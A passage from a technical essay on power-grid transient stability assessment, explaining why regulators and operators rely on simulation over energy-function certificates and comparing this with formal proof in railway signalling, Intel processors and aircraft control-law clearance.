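Taken alone, the sentence leaves some room for other methods. A direct method also runs on a computer, uses a model and simulates the fault itself, so a planner could argue that an energy calculation is "based on" a simulation model. The detailed parts of R4 remove most of that room. Planners must simulate the disconnection of everything that relays and other automatic controls would disconnect, including lines that trip because of the swings. They must also simulate breakers that reclose automatically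 within a second of a fault, including when the fault is still there, and the exciters, stabilizers and direct-current links that affect the area under study.

The table compares what planners have to show with what they could show with an energy margin. NERC does not discuss energy methods in the standard, so the right-hand column is an inference from how the methods work.

| What the planner has to show | Could an energy margin show it? |
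|---|---|
| No generator loses step after the loss of a single element | Yes, if the method is sound for the model |
| If a generator loses step after a more severe failure, the swings disconnect nothing beyond it and its direct connections | No, because the energy test ends once a generator loses step |
| Power swings die away acceptably | No, because the same energy function can fit a model with or without damping |
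| Voltage does not stay too low for too long | Not with a classical energy function, which assumes constant voltages |
| Which relays operate during the swings | No, because that depends on the path of the swings |
| Why the planner chose these contingencies | Partly, by ranking faults by severity |

The last row matters because NERC doesn't require planners to study every possible failure. They can choose the ones they expect to be most severe, as long as they can produce a rationale. A planner could use BCU to make that choice and then simulate the faults it ranks as most severe.

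Requirement R6 also allows some use of energy margins, because planners define and document their own "criteria or methodology" for identifying instability, such as a cascade of failures. A planner could flag any case with an energy margin below 10 percent. For the single generator in the earlier examples, this would flag the 0.26-second fault, which leaves a margin of only 2 percent but passes a simulation that checks only for loss of step. However, R4 still applies, so an energy margin could supplement a simulation but not replace it.

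NERC gives no reason in TPL-001 for requiring simulation. The rule can't have started the practice, because its first version took effect in April 2005, and Western utilities were already using a shared simulation model for stability studies when their grid broke apart in August 1996. NERC probably wrote down what planners were already doing.

TPL-001-5.1 took effect on July 1, 2023. Ianni (2024), in *TPL-001-5.1 Implementation Plan*, notes that planners have until July 2029 to finish fixing the problems they find in one category of fault, where a part of the protection system that has no backup fails. A successor, TPL-001-6, had won 87.5 percent of an industry ballot by August 2026, according to Texas RE's *NERC Standards Review Forum (NSRF) Public Meeting Agenda* (2026). NERC's board was due to consider it in October, and it would then need approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission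 (FERC). FERC approved the previous package of standards more than three months after NERC filed them, in *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026), so TPL-001-5.1 is almost certainly still in force in December 2026.

The successor is meant to capture the effects of inverter-based plants. In *901 Update*, Calderon (2025) expected it to require planners to include these plants in their models and study whether they stay connected through disturbances. According to Texas RE's *Electromagnetic Transient Modeling Update*, a separate project would revise TPL-001 and three other standards so that planners have the models and tools for electromagnetic transient studies. Both projects would make the required simulations more detailed.

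### What happens in an audit

NERC's *Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet* (2017), a draft for the version before the current one, sets out the auditor's job. For each requirement, the planner explains in its own words how it complies and lists the supporting files, with dates and page numbers. NERC also asks planners to highlight and bookmark the relevant passages and to provide the current annual assessment and the three before it.

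For R4, the auditor then confirms, among other things, that the planner based its stability studies on computer simulation, that no generator lost step after a single failure, that swings died away acceptably, and that the planner simulated relays and automatic controls. The auditor also checks that the planner documented why it chose the contingencies it studied.

Suppose one contingency is a three-phase fault on a line near a power plant. The planner submits a study with a graph of the rotor angles over ten seconds and a log of which breakers opened and when. The auditor can see that the curves stay together and the swings die away. The auditor can also compare the log with the protection the planner described, and look up why this fault is on the list. This takes engineering knowledge but no special software. If the planner instead submitted only an energy margin of 49 percent, the auditor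 could confirm at most that the generators stayed in step.

Under measure M4, planners have to provide "dated evidence", such as copies of the studies. They can reuse a study that is up to five years old, or an older one with a technical justification, but only if the grid it represents has not materially changed. The date lets an auditor check for changes by asking which power plants have connected since.

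None of the checks for R4 requires the auditor to rerun a simulation, so the audit is mostly an inspection of documents. Neighboring planners are in a better position to repeat and challenge the work, because they have to run similar studies. Each planner has to send them its results within 90 days of finishing its assessment. If a neighbor sends documented comments, the planner has 90 days to respond in writing. Planners also have to coordinate their contingency lists, so that studies on one side of a boundary include failures on the other side that could matter there.

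A planner could pass every R4 check with a model that contains the wrong type of exciter. The R1 checks wouldn't catch the error either, because they cover what the model includes, such as existing equipment and demand forecasts, not whether it behaves like the real grid. NERC addresses that in separate standards on model validation.

### European rules leave the method open

Article 38 of the European system operation guideline requires each operator to assess dynamic stability at least once a year, but the guideline has no equivalent of NERC's sentence about simulation. The UK has kept the article in its own law as *Dynamic stability monitoring and assessment*. Operators carrying out a joint assessment must agree on its scope, the data they will exchange, and lists of scenarios and contingencies.

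Article 38 also has rules for "deciding the methods", but these cover when and how often an operator must do an assessment. They don't specify the kind of calculation, so an operator could apparently use an energy function.

European operators still seem to rely on simulation. Most of the stability assessment guidance from ENTSO-E, their association, explains how to run time-domain simulations. An association would be unlikely to write such guidance if its members mostly used something else, though the guidance is not a survey of what every control room does. Legal wording therefore can't fully explain why operators chose simulation.

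One paragraph of Article 38 requires operators to coordinate their methods when one network could affect the stability of another. An operator that wanted to use a certificate in such a case would also have to persuade its neighbors, which may discourage it from changing methods alone.

### Why a certificate should be easier to audit

A serious argument for auditors to prefer certificates is that a proof is often much easier to check than to find. For example, finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take a computer years, but anyone can multiply them to confirm the answer.

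Some certificates have the same advantage. In Vu and Turitsyn's method, optimization software searches for numbers that satisfy a set of matrix inequalities. An auditor can use a short program to put the numbers into the inequalities and confirm that they hold, without trusting the optimization software or even having a copy of it. A second auditor can write another program to check the first.

To repeat a simulation study, an auditor needs a simulator and every equipment model that the planner used, including compiled code that manufacturers keep secret. Repeating the study can also take a long time, about 33 hours for TEPCO's full list. The auditor would still have to ask what the planner left off the list. A certificate covers every state in a region, so the planner can't omit inconvenient states within it.

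This argument is right about checking the inference, at least for certificates whose conditions are easy to check. But BCU's transversality condition is hard to check, and so is a neural certificate for a large system. The certificates an auditor could check quickly tend to be built on the simplest models.

Even with certificates, an auditor would still have to work through much of the contingency list. Each post-fault network needs its own certificate, so on a grid with 9,000 possible single failures, an auditor might need 9,000 certificates, or a proof that one works for all of those networks. The auditor would also need evidence that each fault leaves the grid inside the certified region, which usually means simulating the fault. A certificate would still help, because the auditor could reuse it to check faults of many types and durations that end with the loss of the same line.

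### What regulators have questioned

The reply to this argument is that auditors mainly doubt the model and the contingency list, and the history of TPL-001 mostly supports that reply. In 2013, FERC's *Transmission Planning Reliability Standards* approved an earlier version but directed NERC to address a gap that could have let planners leave planned maintenance outages of important equipment out of their studies. Under the current standard, planners can't exclude a known outage solely because it is short. NERC also added more failures of protection equipment that has no backup to the contingency list. *TPL-001-5.1 P5 Contingencies and Auditor Expectations*, a set of webinar slides, traces this change to another FERC order.

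NERC has also given more weight to the model. It rates each requirement by the risk a violation would create, and in 2014 it raised R1, which covers the model, from medium to high. R4, which covers the stability studies, is still rated medium. More recently, NERC reported that planners were worried about the lack of accurate modelling data as inverter-based plants spread. The higher rating and the planners' worry both concern the model and data used in a study, rather than whether simulators solve their equations correctly.

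NERC's penalties fit this pattern less well. Failing to identify the contingencies properly is only a "Lower" violation of R4, while failing to base the studies on simulation is "Severe". If the contingency list were NERC's main concern, getting it wrong would probably carry a heavier penalty.

The closest thing to an official reason for preferring simulation is in FERC's February 2026 order, which approved a definition of model validation as "comparing simulation results with measurements" to see how closely they match. Planning coordinators must make these comparisons at least every 24 months, for both steady power flows and a dynamic event. FERC had also told NERC to require owners of many inverter-based plants to install disturbance recorders, so that planners would have measurements to compare.

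Under this definition, nobody can validate a model without simulating it. That would be a good reason for regulators to ask for simulation, but neither FERC nor NERC gives it as the reason for the sentence in R4, so the connection is an inference. FERC did call for a "verifiable" process in its 2013 order, but in discussing plans to cut off some customers' power after a failure, not stability studies.

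### A valid proof about an unvalidated model

To test both arguments, suppose a regulator receives a certificate for the single generator in the earlier examples. The planner uses it to show that the generator survives a 0.25-second fault with an energy margin of 11 percent. The regulator finds no mistakes in the proof, but it has no recordings from the plant or any other way to validate the model.

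In the model, the most power the generator can send out, Pmax, is 1.6. Suppose the true value is 1.5, and the model is wrong because someone entered the wrong figure for a transformer. The critical clearing time is then about 0.249 seconds instead of 0.262, so the generator loses step after the 0.25-second fault. The proof is still valid for the model, but an error of about 6 percent in one number has made its conclusion false for the real generator. The regulator would not find this error by checking the proof.

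A simulation of the same model would have given the same wrong answer, and a regulator that received only the simulation would have had to trust the simulator as well. If nobody can validate the model, the certificate is at least as good as the simulation, and the argument for certificates is stronger.

Suppose the regulator gets a recording of a small, harmless disturbance at the plant. The rotor in the model swings about 1.05 times a second after the disturbance, while the real rotor swings about 1.00 times. If damping is light enough for the swings to last ten seconds, the real rotor will by then be almost half a swing behind. Anyone who lays the simulated curve over the recording can see the difference and look for its cause before a dangerous fault occurs. The certificate consists of a function and a critical energy of 1.096, and no instrument at the plant records either directly.

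Certificates and validation are compatible in principle, because the planner could simulate the certified model just to make this comparison. If the curves matched, the regulator would have a proof about a model that had passed a test against reality, which is better than the proof or the match alone.

On a large grid, however, engineers usually validate a more detailed model than the one they can certify. The regulator must then also check that the simpler model is close enough to the validated one. TEPCO-BCU's developers could not prove this for their exciters.

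Comparing a model with a recording can expose errors, but it can't show that the model is right about every fault on the list. One dynamic event every two years is a small sample, and planners mostly study severe faults that have never happened on their grid. A model can reproduce a mild disturbance well and still be wrong about a severe one, for example because the mild one never pushed an exciter to its limit.

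Neither TPL-001-5.1 nor Article 38 forbids planners from attaching a certificate to a simulation study. But the extra work would not help them in an audit, because a simulation would already satisfy every item on the worksheet's list for R4 that a certificate would.

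## Institutional inertia and the falling cost of simulation

A planner who already satisfies auditors with simulation has little reason to learn another method, and an outsider might call that inertia. Institutional inertia means keeping a practice after the reasons for it have gone. An operator might also keep simulating because switching would cost more than it saves, or because simulation works better, so its behavior alone doesn't reveal the reason.

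Inertia would be the likely explanation if operators had waited many years after researchers answered their technical objections, or if they had rejected a tool that did the whole job better. A faster tool that can't represent relays doesn't do the whole job. If operators were just as slow to adopt new simulation tools, their general slowness can't explain why they preferred simulation to certificates.

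### Speed as a selling point

Researchers promoted direct methods largely for their speed. PS-Wiki's *Extended Equal Area Criterion* (2025) quotes the inventors of EEAC, which reduces a grid to one imaginary generator, as wanting an "ultrafast technique". RTE describes EEAC as a substitute for simulation, dating from a time when operators had little computing power.

In 1992 this was a strong argument. *On-Line Power System Security Analysis*, by Balu, Bertram and colleagues, reported that control centers had only enough computing power for steady-state calculations. It said that direct methods might allow stability studies in near real time, but covered only the first swing. It described running the existing simulation programs on faster and cheaper computers as the "first obvious method".

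That is largely what happened. The table compares the system at China's national dispatch center with two tools that vendors described to Vittal and colleagues for their 2005 survey. *Development of Fast Real-time Online Dynamic Security Assessment System* (Zhou, Shang and colleagues, 2016) provides the figures for China.

| System | Size of network | Computing time for 10 seconds of grid behavior |
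|---|---|---|
| A simulation-only tool, 2005 | 6,000 buses | 13 s |
| TSAT, 2005 | 5,000 buses | 10 s |
| China's national dispatch center, 2016 | 40,000 buses | about 20 s |

At 13 seconds each, one processor can simulate about 69 contingencies in 15 minutes. Contingencies don't depend on one another, so eight processors can simulate about 550. In China, a cluster of about 1,000 processor cores simulated more than 700. If the work grows in proportion to the number of buses, each core did only about four times as much per second as the 2005 processor in the first row, so the number of cores contributed much more to the gain than the speed of each core.

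China's 700 simulations would have taken about four hours on a single core. With a core for each, they could finish in about 20 seconds, but the whole assessment took about ten minutes. About two of those minutes went to collecting and preparing data, which a direct method would have needed too. The system also calculated stability margins and recommended actions. An energy method might have saved more time on the margins, because finding one by simulation usually takes repeated runs.

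Early stopping removed more of the speed advantage. In the single-generator example, the rotor turns back about 0.55 seconds after the start of a 0.25-second fault. With a 0.28-second fault, it has passed the point of no return by about the same time. A program that detects either event can stop the run then, instead of continuing for five or ten seconds. All six vendors in the survey offered some form of early stopping. But a program that stops after the first swing can miss a later loss of step, just as a first-swing energy method can.

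Faster computers can't fully explain why operators chose simulation, because they preferred it before it was fast. According to Balu and colleagues, nobody had yet made online dynamic analysis practical for a large grid in 1992, whether by simulation or by direct methods. Engineers instead ran large numbers of studies offline, traditionally with simulation programs, and turned the results into operating guides. Speed mattered less for these studies because nobody needed the results within minutes. Faster computers later let operators run the same programs in the control room, which removed a reason to change methods.

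Simulating large networks still takes a lot of computation. *Graph-Based Dynamic Activity Prediction for Real-Time Power System Applications* (2026) describes full simulation of every relevant contingency as "computationally prohibitive" on networks with hundreds of thousands of state variables. Studying pairs of failures takes a lot of computation even on small networks. *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (2025) used high-performance computers to study single and double failures on a 73-bus test network, and used stability indicators to shorten the simulations with very little loss of accuracy.

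*A Framework for Robust Assessment of Power Grid Stability and Resiliency* (Vu and Turitsyn, 2015) makes a better case that certificates could reduce computation. Operators repeat their assessments about every 15 minutes because demand and generation keep changing, and they spend most of the computing time on faults that were never dangerous. Vu and Turitsyn propose certificates that cover a whole range of operating points or a whole set of faults. An engineer would do the heavy calculation offline, and the control room would only check that the grid was still within the range. This could save entire rounds of analysis, which would be useful even with a fast simulator. However, their model leaves out line losses and changes in voltage, and they offer the method for screening alongside simulation.

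### The tools on sale in 2005

Vittal and colleagues sent their questionnaire to five companies and the University of Liège, all of which offered stability tools for control rooms. They published the answers without naming the vendors.

| Method | Largest network | Customers or installations reported |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with EEAC | 100,000 buses | ERCOT, the Tennessee Valley Authority and others, not all installed |
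| Simulation with EEAC (TSAT) | 100,000 buses | ERCOT, with the Tennessee Valley Authority to follow |
| Simulation with an energy function | 20,000 buses | Tokyo Electric, Mexico's national power company, Commonwealth Edison |
| Simulation with an energy function | 10,000 buses | Northern States Power, no longer in use |
| Single-machine equivalent (SIME) | 1,500 buses | Test sites in Greece and Italy |
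| Simulation alone | 6,000 buses | None |

All six tools used simulation, and five combined it with a direct method. The two tools with EEAC had overlapping customer lists, so the vendors may have been selling the same software. Even so, buyers in 2005 weren't avoiding direct methods. The only tool that used simulation alone was also the only one without a customer, though there may have been other reasons for that. It also had no filter to shorten the contingency list, couldn't spread the list over several processors, and didn't start automatically when the network changed.

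A hybrid tool can use a direct method as a filter, passing the cases that look clearly safe and sending the rest to the simulator. It can also use one during the simulation. SIME simulates the whole grid and, at each step, combines the generators into one imaginary machine, which it uses to determine when the run can stop and how large the margin is. Every vendor said its tool could model everything a conventional simulator could, which a classical energy function could not have done.

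Vittal and colleagues called hybrids of direct methods and simulation the state of the art for online assessment. Researchers who develop direct methods often recommend hybrids too. *A Direct Method for the Transient Stability Analysis of Transmission Switching Events* advises engineers to use its method as a screen and simulate the cases it finds unstable, "as in most applications of direct methods".

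Hybrids use the speed of direct methods but don't necessarily rely on a proof. A stopping rule or a severity ranking is useful if it is usually right, and operators can check that by simulation. Soundness matters most when the method is used as a filter. Operators who bought hybrids had therefore accepted energy calculations as a tool, but not necessarily a certificate as sufficient evidence of safety.

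### The tool that Northern States Power stopped using

Northern States Power, a utility in Minnesota, could be an example of an operator that rejected a better tool. In the 1990s, EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, developed software for online stability assessment. EPRI's *Prototype on-line dynamic security assessment (DSA) program* identified critical contingencies, which engineers could then analyze with EPRI's simulator, ETMSP. The promised benefit was "substantial economic savings".

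*On-line implementation of dynamic security assessment at Northern States Power Company* (Ejebe, Jing and colleagues, 1999) describes how the results of this research went into the utility's control room. The tool covered the disturbance and the ten seconds after it, and checked for loss of step and for swings that didn't die away. It could run on a schedule, on request or after a significant change in the grid. *On-line implementation of transient stability assessment in an energy management system* (Ejebe, Jing and colleagues, 2000) explains that the project connected EPRI's software to a Siemens control-room system.

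By February 2005 the tool was out of use. The vendor told Vittal and colleagues that it had demonstrated the tool to the industry, but didn't say why its use ended. The tool may have been dropped because it was the only one of the six that couldn't represent relay operations, a feature all ten companies in the operators' survey wanted. Northern States Power had also become part of Xcel Energy, and a merger can lead a company to replace its control-room systems. The project may also have been mainly a demonstration that ended when its funding did.

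None of these explanations requires inertia. The tool also combined an energy function with simulation, so the end of its use doesn't show that the utility preferred simulation to energy methods. It would be evidence of inertia only if the tool had worked well and found dangerous cases that the utility's other studies missed, but had still fallen out of use.

### Data formats, staff and limits

There is better evidence that switching methods is difficult. ENTSO-E says each European operator has set up its data processes around the tools it uses. Studies involving several operators also need neighbors' data for the same moment, and ENTSO-E's working groups were trying to make the formats compatible. To adopt a method that needed a different model, an operator would have to convert its own data and then persuade its neighbors to provide theirs.

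One company in the operators' survey had bought TSAT and was connecting it to its control center. It wrote that any new tool should keep "data format compatibility" with TSAT and use many of the same concepts. Another company ranked its difficulties with an existing tool. Bad measurements came first, followed by maintaining and expanding the model, and continuing staff training came sixth. Certificates would not have removed any of these difficulties. They might have added a second model to maintain, because engineers would still have needed the detailed one for simulation.

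These costs made it rational to stay with simulation, but they also resulted from earlier choices. Operators had already paid for simulation models, training and data exchange, so a new method had to be much better to justify paying again. If the industry had built its data systems around energy functions in the 1970s, simulation might have faced a similar barrier.

Another respondent seemed more conservative. Asked whether the tool should calculate operating limits, it said it was "not sure the business is ready for automatic updating" of stability limits in real time. It wanted timely results but wanted operators to decide what to do. Its doubt was about how much software should decide, so it would apply equally to limits from a simulator. The other nine companies wanted the tool to calculate limits, and one called this the main reason to have such a tool.

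Hydro-Québec, the Canadian utility, gives a financial reason for not calculating its limits in the control room in real time. It stores limits in a database, and engineers sometimes calculate them more than a year before operators use them. In CIGRE's *On-going Research and Development*, the utility accepts that some of these limits are too conservative, but says real-time limits would bring only modest economic gains because they would arrive too late for transactions that companies have already planned. An instant, perfectly accurate stability certificate would have the same problem.

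Hydro-Québec expected larger gains from faster planning. A complete study of a main corridor took several months, and the utility wanted an answer within a couple of days when it could foresee a constraint a week ahead. It insisted that any new process be built "in continuity with the current process", which could reflect switching costs or inertia. It also objected on technical grounds that it was difficult or impossible for existing methods of contingency analysis to be both fully reliable and efficient, given its detailed models and its voltage and frequency requirements.

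Even simulation tools can take a long time to reach the control room. A vendor in the 2005 survey said it had already delivered a transient stability tool to ERCOT, but according to Madam, ERCOT added TSAT to its online assessment only in November 2024. ERCOT may have used the earlier tool offline in the meantime, but the gap of almost 20 years still suggests that buying software is a small part of adopting online assessment. Because TSAT relies on simulation, hostility to certificates can't explain the delay.

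### Operators that adopted direct methods

Some operators did more than buy a hybrid from a vendor. Tokyo Electric, for example, helped develop TEPCO-BCU. The publisher of Chiang's 2010 textbook says that twelve major utilities in Asia and North America had adopted BCU methods. This claim comes from an advertisement for a book by the method's inventor, but it is plausible because the 2005 vendor survey independently names a few utilities that had bought tools with energy functions. The advertisement doesn't define "adopted", which could mean anything from holding a license to relying on the method every day.

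China gave EEAC a more important role. Xue's *Fast analysis of stability using EEAC and simulation technologies* (1998) describes FASTEST, a program that combines EEAC with simulators such as ETMSP. It calculates stability margins and power flow limits, and helps choose actions that keep the grid stable. Xue's later *Defense Schemes Against Power System Blackouts in China with High Load Growth* reports that control schemes supported by EEAC had "served well for 2-3 years".

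These schemes regularly updated a table of preventive and emergency actions as conditions on the grid changed. An emergency action might be to disconnect certain generators after a particular fault. A mistake in the table could lead to the wrong action during a real emergency, so this is a more demanding use than ranking faults for an engineer to study. Xue, as one of EEAC's inventors, had an interest in its success. But the schemes show that the operators of a large grid could put a direct method into service when they had a use for the results.

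China also invested heavily in simulation. By 2016 its national dispatch center was running about 25 million online simulations a year, compared with 20,000 offline. Zhou and colleagues wanted to cut the time for an assessment from ten minutes to less than one. They saw little room for improving the existing algorithms and proposed instead to store past simulation results and search them for similar cases. A stored result for a similar case doesn't prove anything about the present one, so this plan was even further from a stability certificate than simulating the present case.

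### Why RTE returned to EEAC

The French grid had the longest delay. In 1992, Xue and colleagues published a large and mostly successful test of EEAC on it in *Extended Equal Area Criterion Revisited*. More than 30 years later, Elfeghali (2024) described RTE's dynamic stability as "ensured by time-domain simulations". After limited success with machine learning on its operational data, RTE has now returned to EEAC to shorten its contingency lists.

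In work presented in 2026, RTE's engineers compared an open-source version of EEAC with Eurostag, RTE's reference simulator. They used real cases from the French transmission network, with more than 2,000 buses and 400 synchronous machines. They used EEAC to discard obviously safe faults, leaving the rest for detailed simulation. The engineers concluded that, with some precautions, this could cut total computing time by about half.

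They also found two situations in which EEAC was unreliable:

- **Protection acting at different times.** If the breakers at the two ends of a line open at different moments, the grid passes through an intermediate network between the fault and the final network. The basic method goes directly from one to the other.
- **A large generator cut off from the grid.** If breakers isolate a synchronous generator, its angle can drift away without the rest of the grid losing step. A method that still counts the generator in a group's average can then give a misleading result.

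The engineers who reported these failures believed nobody had documented them before. The explanations given here are based on how EEAC works. A sensible precaution would be to send any fault of either kind straight to the simulator, regardless of the EEAC result. This protects against the known failures, but it reduces the computing time saved and requires a program that can recognize such faults in advance.

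Halving the computing time is a useful but modest gain, much smaller than the saving in the TEPCO-BCU trial. If EEAC itself takes almost no time, the faults it can't discard still account for about half of the original simulation work. RTE could get roughly the same speed by doubling its processors, without any risk of a filter wrongly discarding a dangerous fault.

The need for screening changed during the long delay, so inertia may not be the only reason for it. RTE used to rely on offline studies of a limited number of dangerous cases. More renewable generation and cross-border trade have since increased the number of critical situations, and it has become harder to set simple limits in advance that aren't too conservative. RTE therefore wants to assess stability in real time, where computing speed matters more. The failures found in 2026 also show that the 1992 test left some technical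 objections unresolved.

### How much inertia explains

Inertia explains little of why operators refused to rely on certificates alone. Certificate methods still couldn't represent much of the equipment on real grids, and the fastest direct methods had no proof that covered the detailed model. Many operators and vendors also adopted direct methods where those methods helped, which is hard to reconcile with a general refusal to change.

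Inertia more plausibly explains part of why screening spread slowly. By 2005 vendors were selling hybrids, and TEPCO-BCU had done well in its trial. Yet in 2024 Anderson and colleagues still found dynamic tools of any kind uncommon in control rooms. They blame ongoing costs, which apply to simulation too.

The falling cost of simulation made it easier for operators to put off adopting direct methods. An operator that did nothing about them in 1992 could buy a much faster simulator a decade later and keep its models, data formats and training. Waiting was less attractive for an operator with expensive stability limits and a growing list of dangerous cases. RTE's renewed interest in EEAC fits that pattern.

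The strongest evidence for inertia would be an operator that ran a hybrid and a full simulator side by side, found that the hybrid missed nothing and cost less overall, and still dropped the hybrid. Northern States Power is the closest known case, but the published accounts don't compare its tool with a full simulator in this way.

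## Other industries where proof replaced testing, and where it did not

We can't tell from one utility's abandoned tool whether grid operators were slow to change or right to keep simulation, but engineers in other industries have faced a similar choice. If operators kept simulation because certificates were conservative and modelling was burdensome, proof should have been more successful where a failed proof does little harm and the model is easy to write. Proof did become more common in railway signalling and processor arithmetic. Engineers continued to rely on simulation to clear aircraft control laws, and realistic simulation became more common in the analysis of reactor accidents.

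One hypothesis that would explain all four cases is that proof replaces testing where the model is the design itself, but not where engineers have to infer the model from the world. A program's source code specifies exactly what the program is supposed to do at each step, while a grid model is a collection of estimates about turbines, relays and customers' motors.

### Paris Metro line 14

A driverless metro relies on software to keep trains apart, with no one on board to correct a mistake. RATP, the Paris transport operator, decided to have this software proved for line 14, its first fully automated line, which opened in 1998. Atelier B's *The big picture* (2021), a set of slides about the proof tool of that name, traces this decision to problems on line D of the Lyon metro. Engineers there automated the line while its infrastructure was still being developed. The automatic pilot ran into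 budget and schedule problems, and the project, which began in 1979, finished in 1992.

RATP chose the B method, in which engineers prove a program correct as they write it. Suppose the software records which train, if any, may occupy each section of track. The engineer first writes an abstract model with a safety property, such as "no section belongs to two trains", and a list of operations, such as "give section s to train t". Each operation has a condition, in this case that section s is free. The engineer then proves that if the property holds before an operation, it also holds afterwards, and this proof fails if the engineer forgot the condition.

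The reasoning resembles Lyapunov's, but it applies to the steps of a program instead of continuous motion. If the property is true at the start and no operation can make it false, it stays true whatever order the operations happen in. Each of the 20 sections can be empty or assigned to one of the five trains, so a tester who tried every combination would have to check 6²⁰ cases, or more than 3 quadrillion.

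The engineer next replaces the abstract model with more concrete ones, which use arrays and loops instead of sets, and proves that each does only what the previous model allows. A program then translates the last model into ordinary code. For line 14, engineers wrote over 110,000 lines of B, which became about 86,000 lines of Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical systems. The proofs replaced module-by-module testing of the software, although RATP still had to test the assembled trains and equipment. The proofs don't cover the translator, the compiler or the computer that runs the code, so engineers need other safeguards for those.

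The method needed investment before anyone could use it on this scale. Atelier B reports that RATP, the French railways and a transport research institute spent about €3 million over five years turning a prototype into an industrial tool. Siemens, which supplies the train control system, later said that B cost no more than conventional development and was cheaper once validation was included. Siemens has an interest in saying so, but it went on to use B for its other safety-critical software, which is better evidence than the statement.

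CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes an RATP manager who in 1998 called the software "almost perfect the first time". CLEARSY, which sells the B tool, says the software still controls the line after its latest extension. Line 14 is now nearly 30 kilometers long, and RATP expects it to eventually carry a million passengers a day (*Ligne 14 Heritage*).

### Proving an interlocking

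Engineers have since applied proof to railway interlockings, the systems that set points and signals at junctions. An interlocking must never give two trains routes that cross at the same time. Its logic consists largely of yes-or-no variables, such as whether a section of track is occupied or a signal is green, and a computer updates them in a repeating cycle.

To prove an interlocking safe, a program called a solver searches for a state that satisfies the safety property now and breaks it one cycle later. If no such state exists and the interlocking starts out safe, it stays safe. The solver doesn't have to check the states one at a time, which matters because an interlocking with 300 variables has 2³⁰⁰ of them.

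This test can reject a safe design. The solver may find a state that leads to a collision but that the interlocking can never reach, such as a set of points locked in both directions. The engineer then proves that the state is impossible, adds that fact to the safety property and runs the solver again. This takes time, but it doesn't require running fewer trains. On a grid, operators often have to respond to a rejected case by sending less power or running the simulation anyway.

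The European railway software standard EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023, "highly recommended" formal methods for software at the two highest safety levels. A developer that didn't use a highly recommended technique had to justify the alternative. The standard also accepted combinations of other techniques, including testing, so a supplier could certify an interlocking without a proof. RATP, the customer for line 14, asked for proof even though it had no legal obligation to use B.

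The proof still depends on the track layout and the equipment that detects trains. Rust or crushed leaves on the rails can insulate a train's wheels from the detection circuit, and the interlocking may then treat an occupied section as empty. The proof about the logic is still valid in that case, but it no longer ensures that the train is safe.

### Intel after the division bug

In 1994 users found that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions. The divider looked up intermediate values in a table, and five entries were zero when they shouldn't have been. Intel estimated that the error would affect about one in 9 billion random divisions. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million.

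Random testing is poor at finding an error this rare, and there are too many possible inputs to test them all. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009), in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, note that one instruction on two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs. A finished Core i7 running at 2.66 billion cycles a second and testing one input per cycle would need about 10³¹ years to try them all. Before the chip was made, engineers had to test it in simulation, which ran at only two or three cycles a second for the full chip. All the simulation Intel did on a large server farm before manufacture covered no more than a few minutes of one real chip's running time.

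Intel's managers demanded that nothing like the division bug happen again, and its engineers began proving properties of the floating-point unit in 1996, according to *Formally Verifying Processor Security* (McLellan, 2019), a blog post from a company that sells verification tools. At first they used proof in addition to full testing. For the Core i7, they made proof the main method of checking the execution cluster, the part of each core that carries out arithmetic and other operations.

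The engineers used symbolic simulation, which runs a model of the circuit on variables instead of particular numbers. An ordinary simulation of a gate with two inputs needs four runs to cover every combination of 0 and 1. A symbolic simulation names the inputs a and b and calculates the output as a formula, so one run covers all four combinations. The engineers then checked that the formula matched the specification. For harder operations, such as division and multiplication, they split the calculation into stages and proved each stage correct separately.

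Proofs about single operations also assumed that the rest of the circuit was in a legitimate state, so the engineers had to show that the circuit always stays in such states. The property they used had about 800 parts. Kaivola and colleagues attribute its size to the way the chip saves power by stopping the clocks of idle circuits.

Intel's proof work covered more than 2,700 internal instructions and took about 20 person-years. Kaivola and colleagues say a new processor typically occupies over 500 engineers for two to three years, so the proof work was at most about 2 percent of the design effort. The proof team was about the size of a normal testing team for such a unit, "perhaps slightly on the high side". Intel kept simulation for early checks and some stress tests but dropped coverage-driven testing, in which engineers list interesting situations and run random inputs until they have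 hit most of them.

Three bugs in the execution cluster reached the first chips, the fewest for any cluster of the processor. The clusters do different jobs, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Full-chip simulation caught two more bugs that the proofs had missed. Of these five bugs, three were missed because the specifications were incorrect and two because the team hadn't finished the proofs in time. In one case, the execution cluster correctly followed its protocol for communicating with the memory cluster, but the protocol produced the wrong result.

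The team used simulation to look for false assumptions in its proofs. It automatically converted every assumption about the surrounding circuits into a check that ran during full-chip simulations. If a simulation violated an assumption, the proof that relied on it didn't apply to the real design. Kaivola and colleagues call this "extremely useful" and say it led them to correct many assumptions.

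Intel has continued to use proof. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) describes comprehensive proof of execution engines as standard in virtually all of the company's Core projects over two decades. But specifications of arithmetic didn't rule out information leaks. Spectre, a family of attacks made public in 2018, exploited the way processors run instructions ahead of time, and could reveal secret data from chips whose arithmetic was correct. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) report that Intel later used symbolic simulation to look for such leaks and found previously unknown potential leaks in the execution cluster.

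### Clearing an aircraft's control laws

In modern airliners, computers turn the pilot's commands and sensor readings into movements of the surfaces on the wings and tail. The formula they use is called a control law. Before the first flight, the manufacturer has to "clear" this law by showing that the aircraft stays stable and controllable at every permitted speed, altitude and loading. The manufacturer later has to satisfy the aviation authority that the aircraft meets the airworthiness code.

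Engineers don't know some of an aircraft's properties exactly, such as how strongly the air resists a roll or where the center of gravity will be on a given flight. The traditional method, gridding, tests every combination of the highest and lowest values of these uncertain quantities at each flight condition in a grid. With 10 uncertain quantities and 100 flight conditions, this takes 102,400 calculations. With 20 quantities it takes more than 100 million, and the most dangerous combination may still lie between the tested values.

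Monte Carlo simulation chooses the values at random instead. If 10,000 independent runs produce no failure, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that the chance of failure is below about 3 in 10,000, provided the runs draw from realistic ranges. Showing with the same confidence that the chance is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion runs without a failure.

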